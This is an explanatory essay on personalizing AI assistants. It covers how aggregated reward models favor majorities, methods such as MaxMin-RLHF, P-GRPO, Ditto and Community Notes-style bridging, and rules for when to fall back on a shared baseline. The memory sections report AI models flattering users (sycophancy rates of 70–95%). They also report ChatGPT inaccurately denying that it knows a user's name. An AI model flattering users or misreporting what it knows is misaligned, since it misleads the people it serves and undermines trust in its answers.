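A reward model trained on everyone leans toward the majority of all users, just as one fitted to a single cluster leans toward that cluster's majority. A developer who gives people the shared baseline to protect them from their cluster's influence may therefore just be giving them the norm of a larger group. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues more generally that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral about values, citing Arrow's theorem, a 1950 proof that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. The paper concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to reward models, but a small example leads to much the same conclusion.

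### A 70/30 split

Suppose 70% of users want advice about an aging parent to put the adult child's own life first, and 30% want it to put duty first. A reward model trained on all their choices will score the first answer about 0.85 points higher. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that a language model tuned only to maximize the score will then give the first answer every time. It would do the same if the split were 51 to 49. (In CoPL's tests, a uniform model did no better than chance where two equal groups disagreed. With unequal groups, it serves one and fails the other.)

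In practice, developers also penalize the model for straying from its behavior before tuning. With this penalty, the best attainable probability of each answer is proportional to

original probability × e^(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model originally gave both answers equally often, a β of 1 reproduces the 70/30 split, but a β of 0.5 raises the majority's share to 84%, and a β of 0.1 raises it to more than 99.9%. The penalty also preserves any lean the model already had. If it gave the majority's answer 90% of the time before tuning, it would give it 95% of the time afterward, even with a β of 1. Xiao and colleagues propose rewarding the model for varied answers instead, which in theory makes its answers match the split wherever it started. In tests on two small models, this reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%.

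With more than two answers, the majority's favorite may not score highest. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a single reward model ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the alternatives. Suppose raters also see two weaker versions of the duty answer, which everyone likes less than the original. The majority still puts its own answer first and the minority still puts it last, so that answer wins 70% of its comparisons. The original duty answer wins only 30% against the majority's answer but 100% against each weak version, for an average of 77%, so it now scores highest even though nobody's preferences have changed. The baseline therefore depends on both the raters' preferences and which answers the developer shows them.

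Choices between answers also don't show how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant. Most of its users come from wealthy families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. After training on users' choices, the assistant mentions the grants less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts those who need the money.

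### Whose norm is it?

Models' default answers lean toward some groups, though not always toward the majority. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with Americans' answers to 1,498 survey questions. They scored how closely each model's spread of answers matched that of each of 60 demographic groups, with 1 as a perfect match. OpenAI's davinci, which had no training on human feedback, scored 0.77 for both liberals and very conservative people. Its text-davinci-003, which did, scored lower for both groups, with 0.72 for liberals and 0.66 for very conservative people. Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group improved the match only modestly.

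Those models are long obsolete, and other models can lean in a different direction. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied a similar measure to seven publicly available reward models and found that they best matched people from the American South with less formal education. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the order of groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar.

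The baseline's lean can come from the people who supply the preference data and from those who instruct them. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that project managers or clients often decide which values paid raters should prioritize. Developers' home countries seem to matter too. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) cites a comparison of 19 models that found their ideology varied with their geopolitical origin and concluded that complete neutrality may be impossible.

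*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the clearest evidence that the default reflects a narrower range of values than its users hold. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans. The answers varied in whether they expressed traditional or secular values, and in whether they emphasized economic and physical security or individual autonomy. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models.

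People's preferences varied widely in every country, with the average close to balanced. The models' answers in English were almost all secular and focused on autonomy. By the researchers' measure, they matched the preferences of only 41% of people, while the other 59% leaned further toward tradition or security than any of the models did. The models leaned less toward secularism and autonomy in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some shifted toward tradition and security in Hindi. The two scales used to measure these preferences are not neutral, because they come from research based on the World Values Survey, which *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes as embedding Western assumptions.

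This narrowness also limits what any reward model can learn. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers to a request from the same model, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. If none of the four answers about an aging father mentions duty, nobody can choose one that does, and neither a shared reward model nor a pooled one will learn that some people want such an answer. Asking the model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

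Models have learned more about human variety than their default answers show, and this still seems true of recent ones. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had GPT-6 Sol answer survey questions in the roles of many different Americans. On three of five questions, 97% to 100% of these simulated people took the same side. But *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 estimate the percentages for different groups, and the models got the direction of about 80% of real group differences right.

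### Tuning for the worst-served group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) propose a baseline that protects minorities. They first measured how badly a single reward model serves minorities, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users who wanted different kinds of answers. The reward model predicted 70% of the second group's choices when the groups were equal in size, 49% when the first group was twice as large, and 42% when it was ten times as large. They also prove that a group's minimum loss from sharing a reward model grows as the group gets smaller or more distinctive.

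Their method first groups users by which of several reward models best predicts each user's choices, using nearly the same loop as IFCA. It then tunes one language model for everybody. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest expected score and adjusts the model to raise that score.

In one test, judges preferred the MaxMin-RLHF model's answers to the untuned model's 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A model tuned to a single reward model, with ten times as many users in the first group as in the second, scored 55% and 45%. But because MaxMin-RLHF was trained on groups of equal size, it is fairer to compare it with a model tuned to a single reward model trained on equal groups, which scored 56% and 52%. The test had only 50 prompts, so chance could explain much of the remaining difference.

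The method works best when one answer can please both groups. In a smaller experiment, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and the model learned to write reviews that were both. In the care-home example, no answer can please both groups if the only choices are the two one-sided answers. The table shows how often users would get the answer they want under three rules, ignoring the penalty for differing from the original model.

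| Rule for the single model | The 70% get their answer | The 30% get their answer | Average over all users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximize the overall score | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Match the split | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Raise the worst-served group | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Choosing any of these rules means deciding how much a minority should count. Matching the split is less fair than it sounds, because the model has no information about who is asking, so 70% of the people who get the duty answer would have preferred the other one. The third rule ignores the size of the groups, so even a group of 1% would get its preferred answer half the time. Whoever decides which groups to count would then have a lot of power over the baseline.

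### Normalizing within groups

Apple researchers take another approach in P-GRPO, a method that changes how strongly each answer influences training. It builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how they compare. Each answer gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

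GRPO calculates the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for answers to a single prompt. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, calculate them from all earlier rewards in the user's preference group.

Suppose the model writes four answers for a user and she likes one, which gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. Under GRPO, the liked answer has an advantage of about 1.7, whichever group she belongs to. Under P-GRPO, its advantage depends on how often her group likes the model's answers. If the group usually likes half of them, the mean and standard deviation of its rewards are both 0.5 and the advantage is 1. If it usually likes only one in ten, the mean is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the advantage is 3. A rare success with a group that the model serves badly therefore has three times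 as much influence as a success with a group that likes half of the answers.

In the main test, a model had to identify which film on a short list a person watched next. P-GRPO was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for GRPO, although the paper's text gives 65.8% and 63.8% for what seems to be the same test. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups narrowed only from 12.5 to 11.3 percentage points. Variational preference learning was almost as accurate overall, at 75.3%, but had a gap of 23.2 points. When Wang and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, nearly all of P-GRPO's gain disappeared.

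The test did not involve conflicts of value. It grouped people by age, gender and occupation, so it combined pooling with stereotyping. P-GRPO also doesn't repair the shared baseline. Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, which produces one model that treats everyone alike, it trains a model to answer different groups differently, and this brings back the original worry about clusters.

Wang and colleagues warn that users may get answers that increasingly reflect the views they already hold, which could reduce their exposure to other perspectives and contribute to polarization. Users near the boundary between groups may get worse answers, and the method assumes that groups stay the same over time. Wang and colleagues recommend letting users see which group they are in, change it, or opt out.

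### What a partial baseline is good for

A baseline can favor one group and still be useful, partly because its lean is visible to everyone. Elle and the teams led by Santurkar and Zhang could measure how models lean without access to anyone's account, because everyone can query the same default. A pooled assistant may have a different lean for each cluster of users. The people most likely to object to a cluster's lean are outside that cluster, and they never see the answers its members get.

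Everyone also has a right to contest a shared baseline, because it affects them all. A woman who thinks it undervalues duty to parents can show her evidence to other users, who can check it on their own accounts. But the developer doesn't have to act on it, and meanwhile the developer's values may pull every group toward them, as in Tomašev and colleagues' equations.

The last argument for a shared baseline, that it exposes people to norms other than their own, holds mainly for the minority when the baseline follows the majority. In the 70/30 example, the 70% keep hearing their own view, just as they would in a cluster of like-minded people.

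### Averaging views or presenting them

This weakness applies to baselines that average preferences, giving everyone the single answer that scores best overall. A plural baseline would instead describe the main positions fairly, with the reasons for each. The woman asking about her father would read the case for protecting her own life and the case for looking after him at home, whichever she already favored. The majority-default objection refutes the claim that an averaged baseline is neutral and greatly weakens the claim that it provides correction. The objection is much weaker against a plural baseline, because both groups would find their own view there as well as the other side's.

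Some bias would remain in the shared baseline, since someone has to choose which positions to include and how to word them. Including every position would not fix this. Santurkar and colleagues point out that matching people's opinions more closely is not always desirable, for instance when the opinions are racist. An answer about sedatives also shouldn't present the mistaken belief that they prevent falls as one reasonable position among several.

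Moving a model's answers closer to the average opinion doesn't make the baseline plural either. In *Population Fidelity*, Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) trained six models on survey answers from Mexico. The models' average answers moved closer to the Mexican average, but overall the models represented differences between groups of Mexicans no better than before.

Ordinary preference training may even work against plural answers. Suppose each group in the 70/30 example gives its own answer a value of 1, the other group's answer 0, and a two-sided answer 0.8. The two-sided answer has the highest average value, 0.8 compared with 0.7 for the majority's answer. But when people compare answers in pairs, the majority's answer wins 70% of its comparisons and the two-sided one only 50%, so a single reward model scores the majority's answer highest. MaxMin-RLHF would pick the two-sided answer,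 provided its reward models captured that both groups value it almost as much as their own.

People may be fairly open to such answers. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, the average preference was close to balanced, although someone could also get a balanced score by choosing traditional answers to some requests and secular answers to others.

Other requests leave no room for several views. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user writes that she is struggling with a loss. She may want comfort that draws on her faith or comfort that doesn't mention religion, but she is unlikely to want a comparison of the two. If the assistant doesn't ask which she prefers, it has to use some default, and the objection applies fully to that default.

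## Which methods let outside correction into a personalized model?

A plural baseline can correct only the users who receive it, so if an assistant keeps personalizing its answers, outside views have to reach the user through the personalized model. Developers can introduce these views when they train the model, when they rank candidate answers, or when the assistant replies. The feared echo chamber would form in four steps: the system groups people by their values, the groups get different answers, the answers change people's opinions or keep them from changing, and people's ratings shape the next model. The available methods interrupt different steps, and researchers developed most of them for other purposes.

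### Tying a personal model to everyone's

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, train one shared model on everyone's data and a personal model on each user's device. The personal model minimizes

error on the user's own data + (λ/2) × (distance between the personal and shared models)²

The distance is the gap between the two models' parameters, and λ sets how strongly the method penalizes it. If λ is zero, there is no penalty, and each user's model learns only from her own data. As λ grows without limit, the personal model becomes a copy of the shared one.

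If the model has one parameter, the result is a weighted average in which the user's own ratings have a weight of 1/(1 + λ). The table applies this to the earlier shrinkage example, in which a user's ratings of blunt answers average 6 and the population's true liking averages 5.

| λ | Weight on her own ratings | Estimate | Expected squared error, 4 ratings | Expected squared error, 36 ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
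| 0 | 1 | 6.00 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.06 | 0.94 | 5.94 | 2.01 | 0.24 |
| 0.56 | 0.64 | 5.64 | 1.44 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 2.39 | 2.27 |
| No limit | 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

With four ratings, the best λ is 0.56, and Ditto gives the same estimate as shrinkage toward the population. With 36 ratings, the best λ is only 0.06. Li and colleagues prove for a simple case like this that the best λ falls as users supply more data and become less alike. A developer who tunes λ for accuracy will therefore weaken the outside pull on long-standing users. Holding λ at 3 would keep the pull strong, but a user with 36 ratings would get an error nine times as large as if the system had ignored everyone else.

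Ditto is designed to be accurate, perform similarly for all users, and withstand users who send corrupted data. This robustness works against openness, because when attackers corrupt the shared model, honest users' models should be less influenced by it, and the best λ falls further.

Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2020), in *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning*, mix the models directly in a method called APFL:

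personal model = α × local model + (1 − α) × shared model

The system learns a separate α for each user. In theory, the best α approaches 1 for users who have a lot of data or whose data is far from the average, so outliers again learn the least from other users.

In APFL, training can cancel out the shared model's influence, even though the mixture gives that model a share of 1 − α. The method adjusts the local model so that the mixture fits the user's data. Suppose α is 0.5, the shared model's value is 5 and the user's ratings average 6. The local model can settle at 7, which brings the mixture to 6, as if the shared model weren't there. Li and colleagues point out that mixtures of this kind can reduce to purely local models unless something else constrains them, as Ditto's penalty does.

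In Li and colleagues' test on handwritten characters, Ditto reached 83.6% accuracy and APFL 81.1%, compared with 80.4% for the shared model and 62.8% for models trained only on each user's own data. The test did not involve conflicts of value.

In a pooled assistant, a penalty like Ditto's could limit how far one cluster's answers drift from everyone else's, which would weaken the second link. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* proposes but does not test a related idea, bounded personalization, in which a model adapts to each user within safety limits that apply to all.

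However, a pull toward the average gives nobody a reason to change her mind, and it can hold back someone who has found one, as the cluster's average did in the pooled version of Tomašev and colleagues' equations. Anchoring a user to the whole population would help only if other people had already learned what her cluster hadn't. (Tomašev and colleagues' own remedy, weakening the assistant's influence when its user falls behind, would loosen the anchor instead.)

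### Ranking by agreement across camps

In Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. The public sees a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Ranking content higher when it gets this kind of approval is called bridging.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, predict each rating as

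overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. The rater term captures how generously a person rates, and the note term captures how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint. The algorithm learns the viewpoints from the ratings, without information about anyone's politics.

Community Notes uses the same kind of matrix factorization that recommender systems use to find people with similar tastes. A recommender would use the product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints to show each person notes from her own side, but Community Notes uses it to account for partisan approval. Each note also has a separate term for approval that shared viewpoints don't explain, and Community Notes publishes notes for which this term is at least 0.40.

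Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1. The overall mean is 0.3, and everyone is equally generous, so the rater terms are zero.

| | Helpful to the 90 | Helpful to the 10 | Helpful overall | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partisan note | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Broadly liked note | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

For the partisan note, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 in the large camp and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 in the small one. Birdwatch's earlier rule required 84% of raters to find a note helpful, so it would have published the partisan note and held back the broadly liked one. Bridging publishes the broadly liked note and holds back the partisan one, regardless of the size of the camps in this example.

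The algorithm also gives a note little credit when only one camp has rated it. If ten people from the large camp all find a note helpful, the note could be good or merely partisan. The algorithm penalizes large note terms five times as heavily as large viewpoints, so it attributes most of the approval to viewpoint, and the note term comes to only about 0.12.

A developer could score an assistant's answers the same way. In the 70/30 example about aging parents, bridging would in effect give the two groups equal weight. Each one-sided answer would get 0.5, the average of 1 and 0, and the two-sided answer would win with 0.8. Bridging would break the second link by giving both groups the same answer, and weaken the fourth because approval from one cluster would no longer be enough to raise an answer's score. However, users would lose personalization on that question.

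### The record of Community Notes

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the notes in surveys of the site's users. In April 2022, people who saw a note the algorithm selected were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw the post alone. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier survey, notes chosen by this kind of algorithm reduced agreement by 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. People who saw notes during ordinary use of the site were also less likely to share the posts.

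Bridging may also have changed how the volunteers behave. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the months before and after the new rule took effect on February 28, 2022. A measure of how cleanly the volunteers split into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, so volunteers disagreed more often but less along group lines. Other changes on the platform could explain both results. Outside evaluators gave the later notes higher scores on average, but with only 160 notes, the difference was not statistically significant.

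The system's main weakness is that most notes never appear. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, examined 437,396 notes and found that only 10% were ever shown to the public. Of those, 30.2% later disappeared, more often when the post was about health or politics. Once a note became visible, people who usually agreed with its writer gave it more support and people who usually disagreed rated it down, so publishing a note could undo the agreement that got it published. Notes that do appear take an average of 26 hours, according to research that Bertani and colleagues cite, while half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours.

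Agreement is rarest on the subjects where values conflict most. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found that X had published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, but only 7.4% of those about elections, 6.7% about immigration and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza. *Community Notes* (2025) reports the criticism that bridging may neglect claims that are checkable but contested. X can leave a post without a note, but an assistant has to respond to a woman who asks about her father. If no answer appeals to both camps, bridging doesn't determine what the assistant should tell her.

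Bridging also depends on which disagreements the system can represent. Community Notes places everyone on a single line, which roughly tracks left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second dimension, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second dimension and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding the second dimension to the model would not by itself get the more divisive notes published, because their note terms are low with or without it. Someone would have to decide whether a note must bridge both divides or only one.

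An assistant that groups users based on everyday feedback might seek agreement between the wrong groups. If most ratings concern style, the system will look for answers that please both people who like blunt prose and people who like gentle prose. Such an answer could still leave out the case for looking after a parent at home.

When bridging works, it finds common ground, but correction may require something that one side dislikes. The strongest argument against a cluster's view may get poor ratings from its members because it threatens that view. A bridging system would then withhold the argument from the people who most need to hear it. The evidence from Community Notes mostly concerns factual claims, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

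### Deciding whether a memory is relevant

An assistant can also filter its memories about a user before it answers. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) built a gate that classifies each memory as a belief, a preference or a fact about the user, and checks whether the question is objective or personal. Based on both, it keeps the memory, drops it, or rewrites it with a warning, for example that it records the user's belief and not an established fact.

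The gate reduced sycophancy on factual questions in all four small language models tested. Dropping every memory reduced sycophancy the most overall, but it left Llama 3.1 8B with an average accuracy of 13.5% across the benchmark's tasks, many of which required the model to use something it remembered. With the gate, average accuracy was 44.0%. The gate did not clearly outperform the simpler method of adding a warning to every memory. Both methods mostly failed when a stored belief contradicted evidence given to the model, and sycophancy in those cases remained at 70% or higher.

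*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that keeps all the stored memories but sorts them under headings such as health, work and family. Across seven models, sorting reduced the rate at which memories from one part of life leaked into answers about another by an average of 8.8 percentage points. The models were no less likely to use helpful memories, but sycophancy stayed at about 95%. Retrieving only memories that resembled the question cut leakage from 56.2% to 24.4%, but raised failures to use a helpful memory from 23.3% to 71.3%.

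Checking whether past conversations are relevant may not keep answers broad, either. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, models left out useful options when they could draw on past conversations, even though an earlier step had decided whether the question called for those conversations.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tries to reduce the loss in user satisfaction by learning from users' judgments of how memory should shape an answer. This could prevent intrusive or pointless references to a user's life. But people like answers that agree with them, so a gate trained on their approval might keep the memories that make an assistant more likely to agree with them.

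Gates of this kind act on the second link, and they suit questions of fact better than questions of value. If the woman once told her assistant that children owe their parents nothing, that memory is relevant when she asks about a care home. A relevance gate would therefore keep it, and the assistant could still repeat her own view to her. Labeling the memory as a belief might help, but these studies did not test whether it makes answers about values more balanced.

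Memory gates also don't affect pooling, because what a system has learned from similar users is stored in the user embedding or the cluster's parameters. To gate pooling, the assistant would have to ignore the embedding for some questions and score answers with the shared model.

### Showing answers from other clusters

A more direct approach is to show people what other clusters prefer. With a system like CoPL, a developer could score the candidate answers a second time using the embedding of a typical user from another cluster. The assistant would then show the top-scoring answer below the user's usual one, labeled as one that people with different preferences favored. The woman would get her usual blunt advice, followed by an answer that took seriously what her father would lose by leaving his home.

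This would act on the third link by giving her reasons she might otherwise never see, and it could also weaken the fourth. People can rate only what the system shows them, so it's impossible to tell from a cluster's data whether its members have rejected a view or never seen it. If one answer in 20 came from outside the cluster, their ratings would begin to show the difference.

No one seems to have tested this on a pooled assistant. Rathje and colleagues' experiments with challenging chatbots offer some support for it, as does Conlon and Schwardmann's finding on opposing arguments. It would probably lower users' satisfaction and trust, since people considered the challenging chatbots biased.

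The evidence from social media is less encouraging. The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources found no such benefit, and Wojcik and colleagues cite evidence that breaking up echo chambers can increase polarization. The experiments on hostile posts suggest that a post's content matters more than which side it comes from. Another cluster's favorite answer might express contempt for people like the user, so picking it automatically could backfire. A developer could use bridging as a filter, taking the answers that the other cluster likes and choosing one that the user's own cluster finds reasonable. This would exclude insults but might also exclude the most challenging arguments.

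### Letting users see and leave their group

Joshi (2024), in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*, argues that users will have to choose how much agreement they want from their AI, because companies may not profit from building in dissent and governments that required it would come into conflict with freedom of speech. In a pooled system, that choice would include the controls over grouping that the P-GRPO paper recommends. These controls act on the first link, because someone who leaves her group stops borrowing its preferences.

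Existing controls show how hard this is in practice. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people in 2025 and had another 800 ask their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts standard questions. Among the ChatGPT users, 68% did not know they could inspect its stored memories about them. Asking the chatbot instead was unreliable, since ChatGPT denied knowing the user's name 39% of the time when the user had supplied it in the settings.

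People also struggled to specify what they wanted. The survey participants wrote instructions on when a chatbot should personalize, and many were too vague to follow, such as a request to personalize wherever a unique response was required. Participants also disagreed, with 22% telling the chatbot not to personalize for work and 9% wanting personalization only for work.

Seeing the effects of personalization changed people's choices far more than seeing the stored data did. After reviewing their stored memories, 91% of the participants said they would keep using memory. By the end of the study, after they had seen how their chatbots personalized answers, only 26% wanted to keep personalization on. This suggests that a control over grouping would work better if it showed a user answers to the same question with and without her group's influence, rather than an uninformative label such as "cluster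 7".

Leaving a group can also make predictions less accurate. In the shrinkage example, if the system had grouped a user with four ratings correctly, switching from her group's average to the population's would raise her expected error from 0.69 to 1.44. The loss would be greater for people whom the shared baseline serves badly. In Wang and colleagues' survey, Black respondents worried more than white respondents about both stereotyped and generic answers, as did women compared with men. Opting out protects them from stereotyped answers but leaves them with generic ones that may not suit them.

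Letting users change clusters could worsen the problem it is meant to solve. A user who sees sample answers from several clusters will probably pick the cluster whose answers she already agrees with. She would then be choosing her moral advisers by her own moral judgment, as in Nguyen's runaway echo chamber, although she would at least know she had chosen them.

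## When should a personalized assistant fall back on the shared baseline?

Many users will never look for a setting that shows or changes their group, so a pooled assistant needs a default. For each request, it must either follow what similar users prefer or fall back on the answer everyone gets. Researchers and companies have published limits on personalization, but most specify what nobody may personalize and who decides the rest. They are less helpful for ordinary questions, such as whether to move a father into a care home.

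### Limits by authority and by subject

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues proposed three tiers of limits. In the top tier, the company that provides the model must block output that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content. In the second, that company, or one that builds an application on the model, may add its own restrictions and requirements. In the third, users decide everything else. No tier can override the one above it.

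The middle tier could do the most for correction. For example, a company could require a personalized model to present several viewpoints on contentious topics, such as whether to legalize cannabis, which would give the personalized assistant a plural baseline. But the requirement is optional, and the proposal leaves open which principles companies should use to decide what to restrict or require. In their 2024 version, Kirk and colleagues accept that companies will set different limits. One might let users adapt a model to far-right or far-left values, while another permits only centrist positions. A user's choice of assistant would then determine whether she gets the other side's case.

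*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* proposes different limits on personalization for different subjects. A model could freely adapt its style, tone, format and level of expertise, because these mainly affect the user. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties would stay the same for everyone. On value-laden topics and in emotionally charged situations, a model could adapt only with transparency, user control and active safeguards against reinforcing harmful patterns.

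One of the paper's proposed safeguards is a diversity constraint, under which the system would satisfy the user's preferences as well as it could while still exposing her to diverse viewpoints. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would rate a one-sided answer 9 out of 10, the same answer with the best opposing argument 8, and a neutral survey 5. Without a constraint, the system picks the one-sided answer. If every answer must include a serious opposing argument, it picks the one she rates 8, which she likes almost as much. The paper does not specify how to measure diversity, and a developer who only counted viewpoints could meet the target with weak arguments. The paper suggests that many users would welcome the constraint, since people have preferences about their preferences, such as not wanting to live in a filter bubble.

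The paper's dividing line is whether a behavior mainly affects the user or also affects other people. This doesn't settle the care-home question, where the decision depends on the daughter's values but much of the burden falls on her father. It also doesn't always work for questions of fact. If the woman took sleeping pills herself because she mistakenly believed they prevent falls, she might be the only one hurt, but the assistant still shouldn't adapt to her belief.

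### The companies' own rules

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new text is based on five values, including faithfulness to human intent. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news article, describes a new section on how models should use earlier conversations, memory, files and tool results. The model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and shouldn't turn a one-time request into a lasting preference. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level of authority. If a user asks how the model used her context, the model should answer fully and accurately.

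These levels of authority matter for contested topics. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users can explicitly override a "user-level" principle, while context alone can override a guideline. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, also by Mowshowitz, reports that the February 2025 version of the Model Spec placed two relevant rules at the user level: to "assume an objective point of view" and to present perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion. A user could therefore ask for a one-sided answer, but a guess about her politics would not justify one. Mowshowitz considers the October version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice.

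Preferences borrowed from similar users don't fit this scheme well, because the user never stated them and the model did not infer them from her conversations. If they are stored in a user embedding or a reward model, the assistant may be unable to report them even when she asks.

According to another new passage of the Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. The model should instead point out consequences the user may have overlooked and help her reflect. It should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

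Anthropic relies less on rules than OpenAI does. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behavior Anthropic intends for its model, Claude, and takes precedence over the company's other guidance. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec. For a personalized assistant, an approach based on character leaves more to the model's judgment about when a user's views should shape an answer. This may work better in unforeseen cases, but outsiders can more easily check whether a model followed a rule. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents describe.

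### Five tests

None of these limits is specific to preferences borrowed from similar users. The five tests below are an original synthesis of the published limits and the evidence on pooling, not an established standard, and nobody has tried them on a real assistant. For each request, the developer or the assistant would check:

- whether it concerns taste, contested values, facts or safety
- how much of the estimate of what the user wants comes from her own data
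- whether clusters disagree about it
- who would bear the cost of a mistake
- whether the user would endorse the adaptation if she saw it

An assistant can fall back on the shared baseline for some parts of an answer and personalize others. An answer has a tone, examples, a selection of options and considerations, and often a conclusion. On a matter of taste, the assistant may borrow all four from similar users. On a contested value, it may borrow the tone and examples and put the user's likely priorities first, but it should include every serious position and take its conclusion from the shared baseline. That baseline has to be plural, because an averaged one tends to favor the majority. On facts and safety, the conclusion should follow the evidence, whatever any group prefers.

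The user's share of the data indicates whether an adaptation reflects her or her neighbors. In the earlier shrinkage example, a user with four ratings supplied 31% of the estimate, and she would need nine ratings to supply half. A developer could require the user to supply at least half before the assistant personalizes its conclusion on a question of value. Only ratings on the subject of that question should count, so the woman in the care-home example, who had rated only style, supplied none of the relevant data.

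Disagreement between clusters means different things for different kinds of question. For recipes, it is the reason to personalize, and for facts, it is a sign that at least one cluster is wrong. For values, it means that the answer a user gets depends on which cluster the system has put her in. Suppose 80% of one cluster and 30% of another prefer advice that puts the adult child's own life first. If a newcomer is equally likely to belong to either, the chance that she prefers it is 55%, little better than a coin toss. If the figures were 80% and 76%, putting her in the wrong cluster would make little difference.

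The cost of a mistake determines how sure the system should be. Suppose a well-matched answer is worth one point more to the user than the baseline's answer, and a badly matched one is worth c points less. Borrowing then pays off on average only if the chance of a good match is greater than

c / (1 + c)

The system needs to be right more than half the time if a wrong personalized answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and more than 90% of the time if it does nine times as much harm. This calculation is reasonable only when the user herself bears the harm. A daughter's satisfaction with the advice she gets does not compensate her father for a bad decision, so the assistant should use the shared baseline instead of a conclusion borrowed from similar users when a mistake would harm other people.

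It is hard to predict whether a user would endorse an adaptation. Kirk and colleagues do not claim that personalization leads to outcomes users would endorse on reflection, particularly when a system learns from implicit signals. The system therefore has to show the user what it did. Mowshowitz reads the Model Spec as instructing models to work context into their answers silently or naturally when possible. That is suitable for a remembered allergy, but a value borrowed from similar users needs a visible note, such as "People who rated answers as you did tended to prefer this advice."

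The kind of question determines the maximum a system may borrow from similar users, and the other tests can only lower that limit. On questions of value, an explicit request from the user can raise it again, because she has made the choice herself.

### Four requests

The table applies the tests to four requests. "Borrow" means that the system may use what it has learned from similar users.

| Request | Tone | Examples | Selection | Conclusion |
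| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What to cook for dinner | Borrow | Borrow | Borrow, except on allergies and food safety | Borrow |
| How to care for an aging parent | Borrow | Borrow | Borrow the order, but keep every serious option | Fall back on the main positions and their reasons |
| Whether a child should have the measles vaccine | Borrow | Borrow | Start with the parent's concern, but keep all important risks and benefits | Fall back on the evidence, adjusted for the child's health |
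| Whom to vote for | Borrow | Use the same kind for each candidate | Use the issues the user names, or a standard list | Fall back on a comparison |

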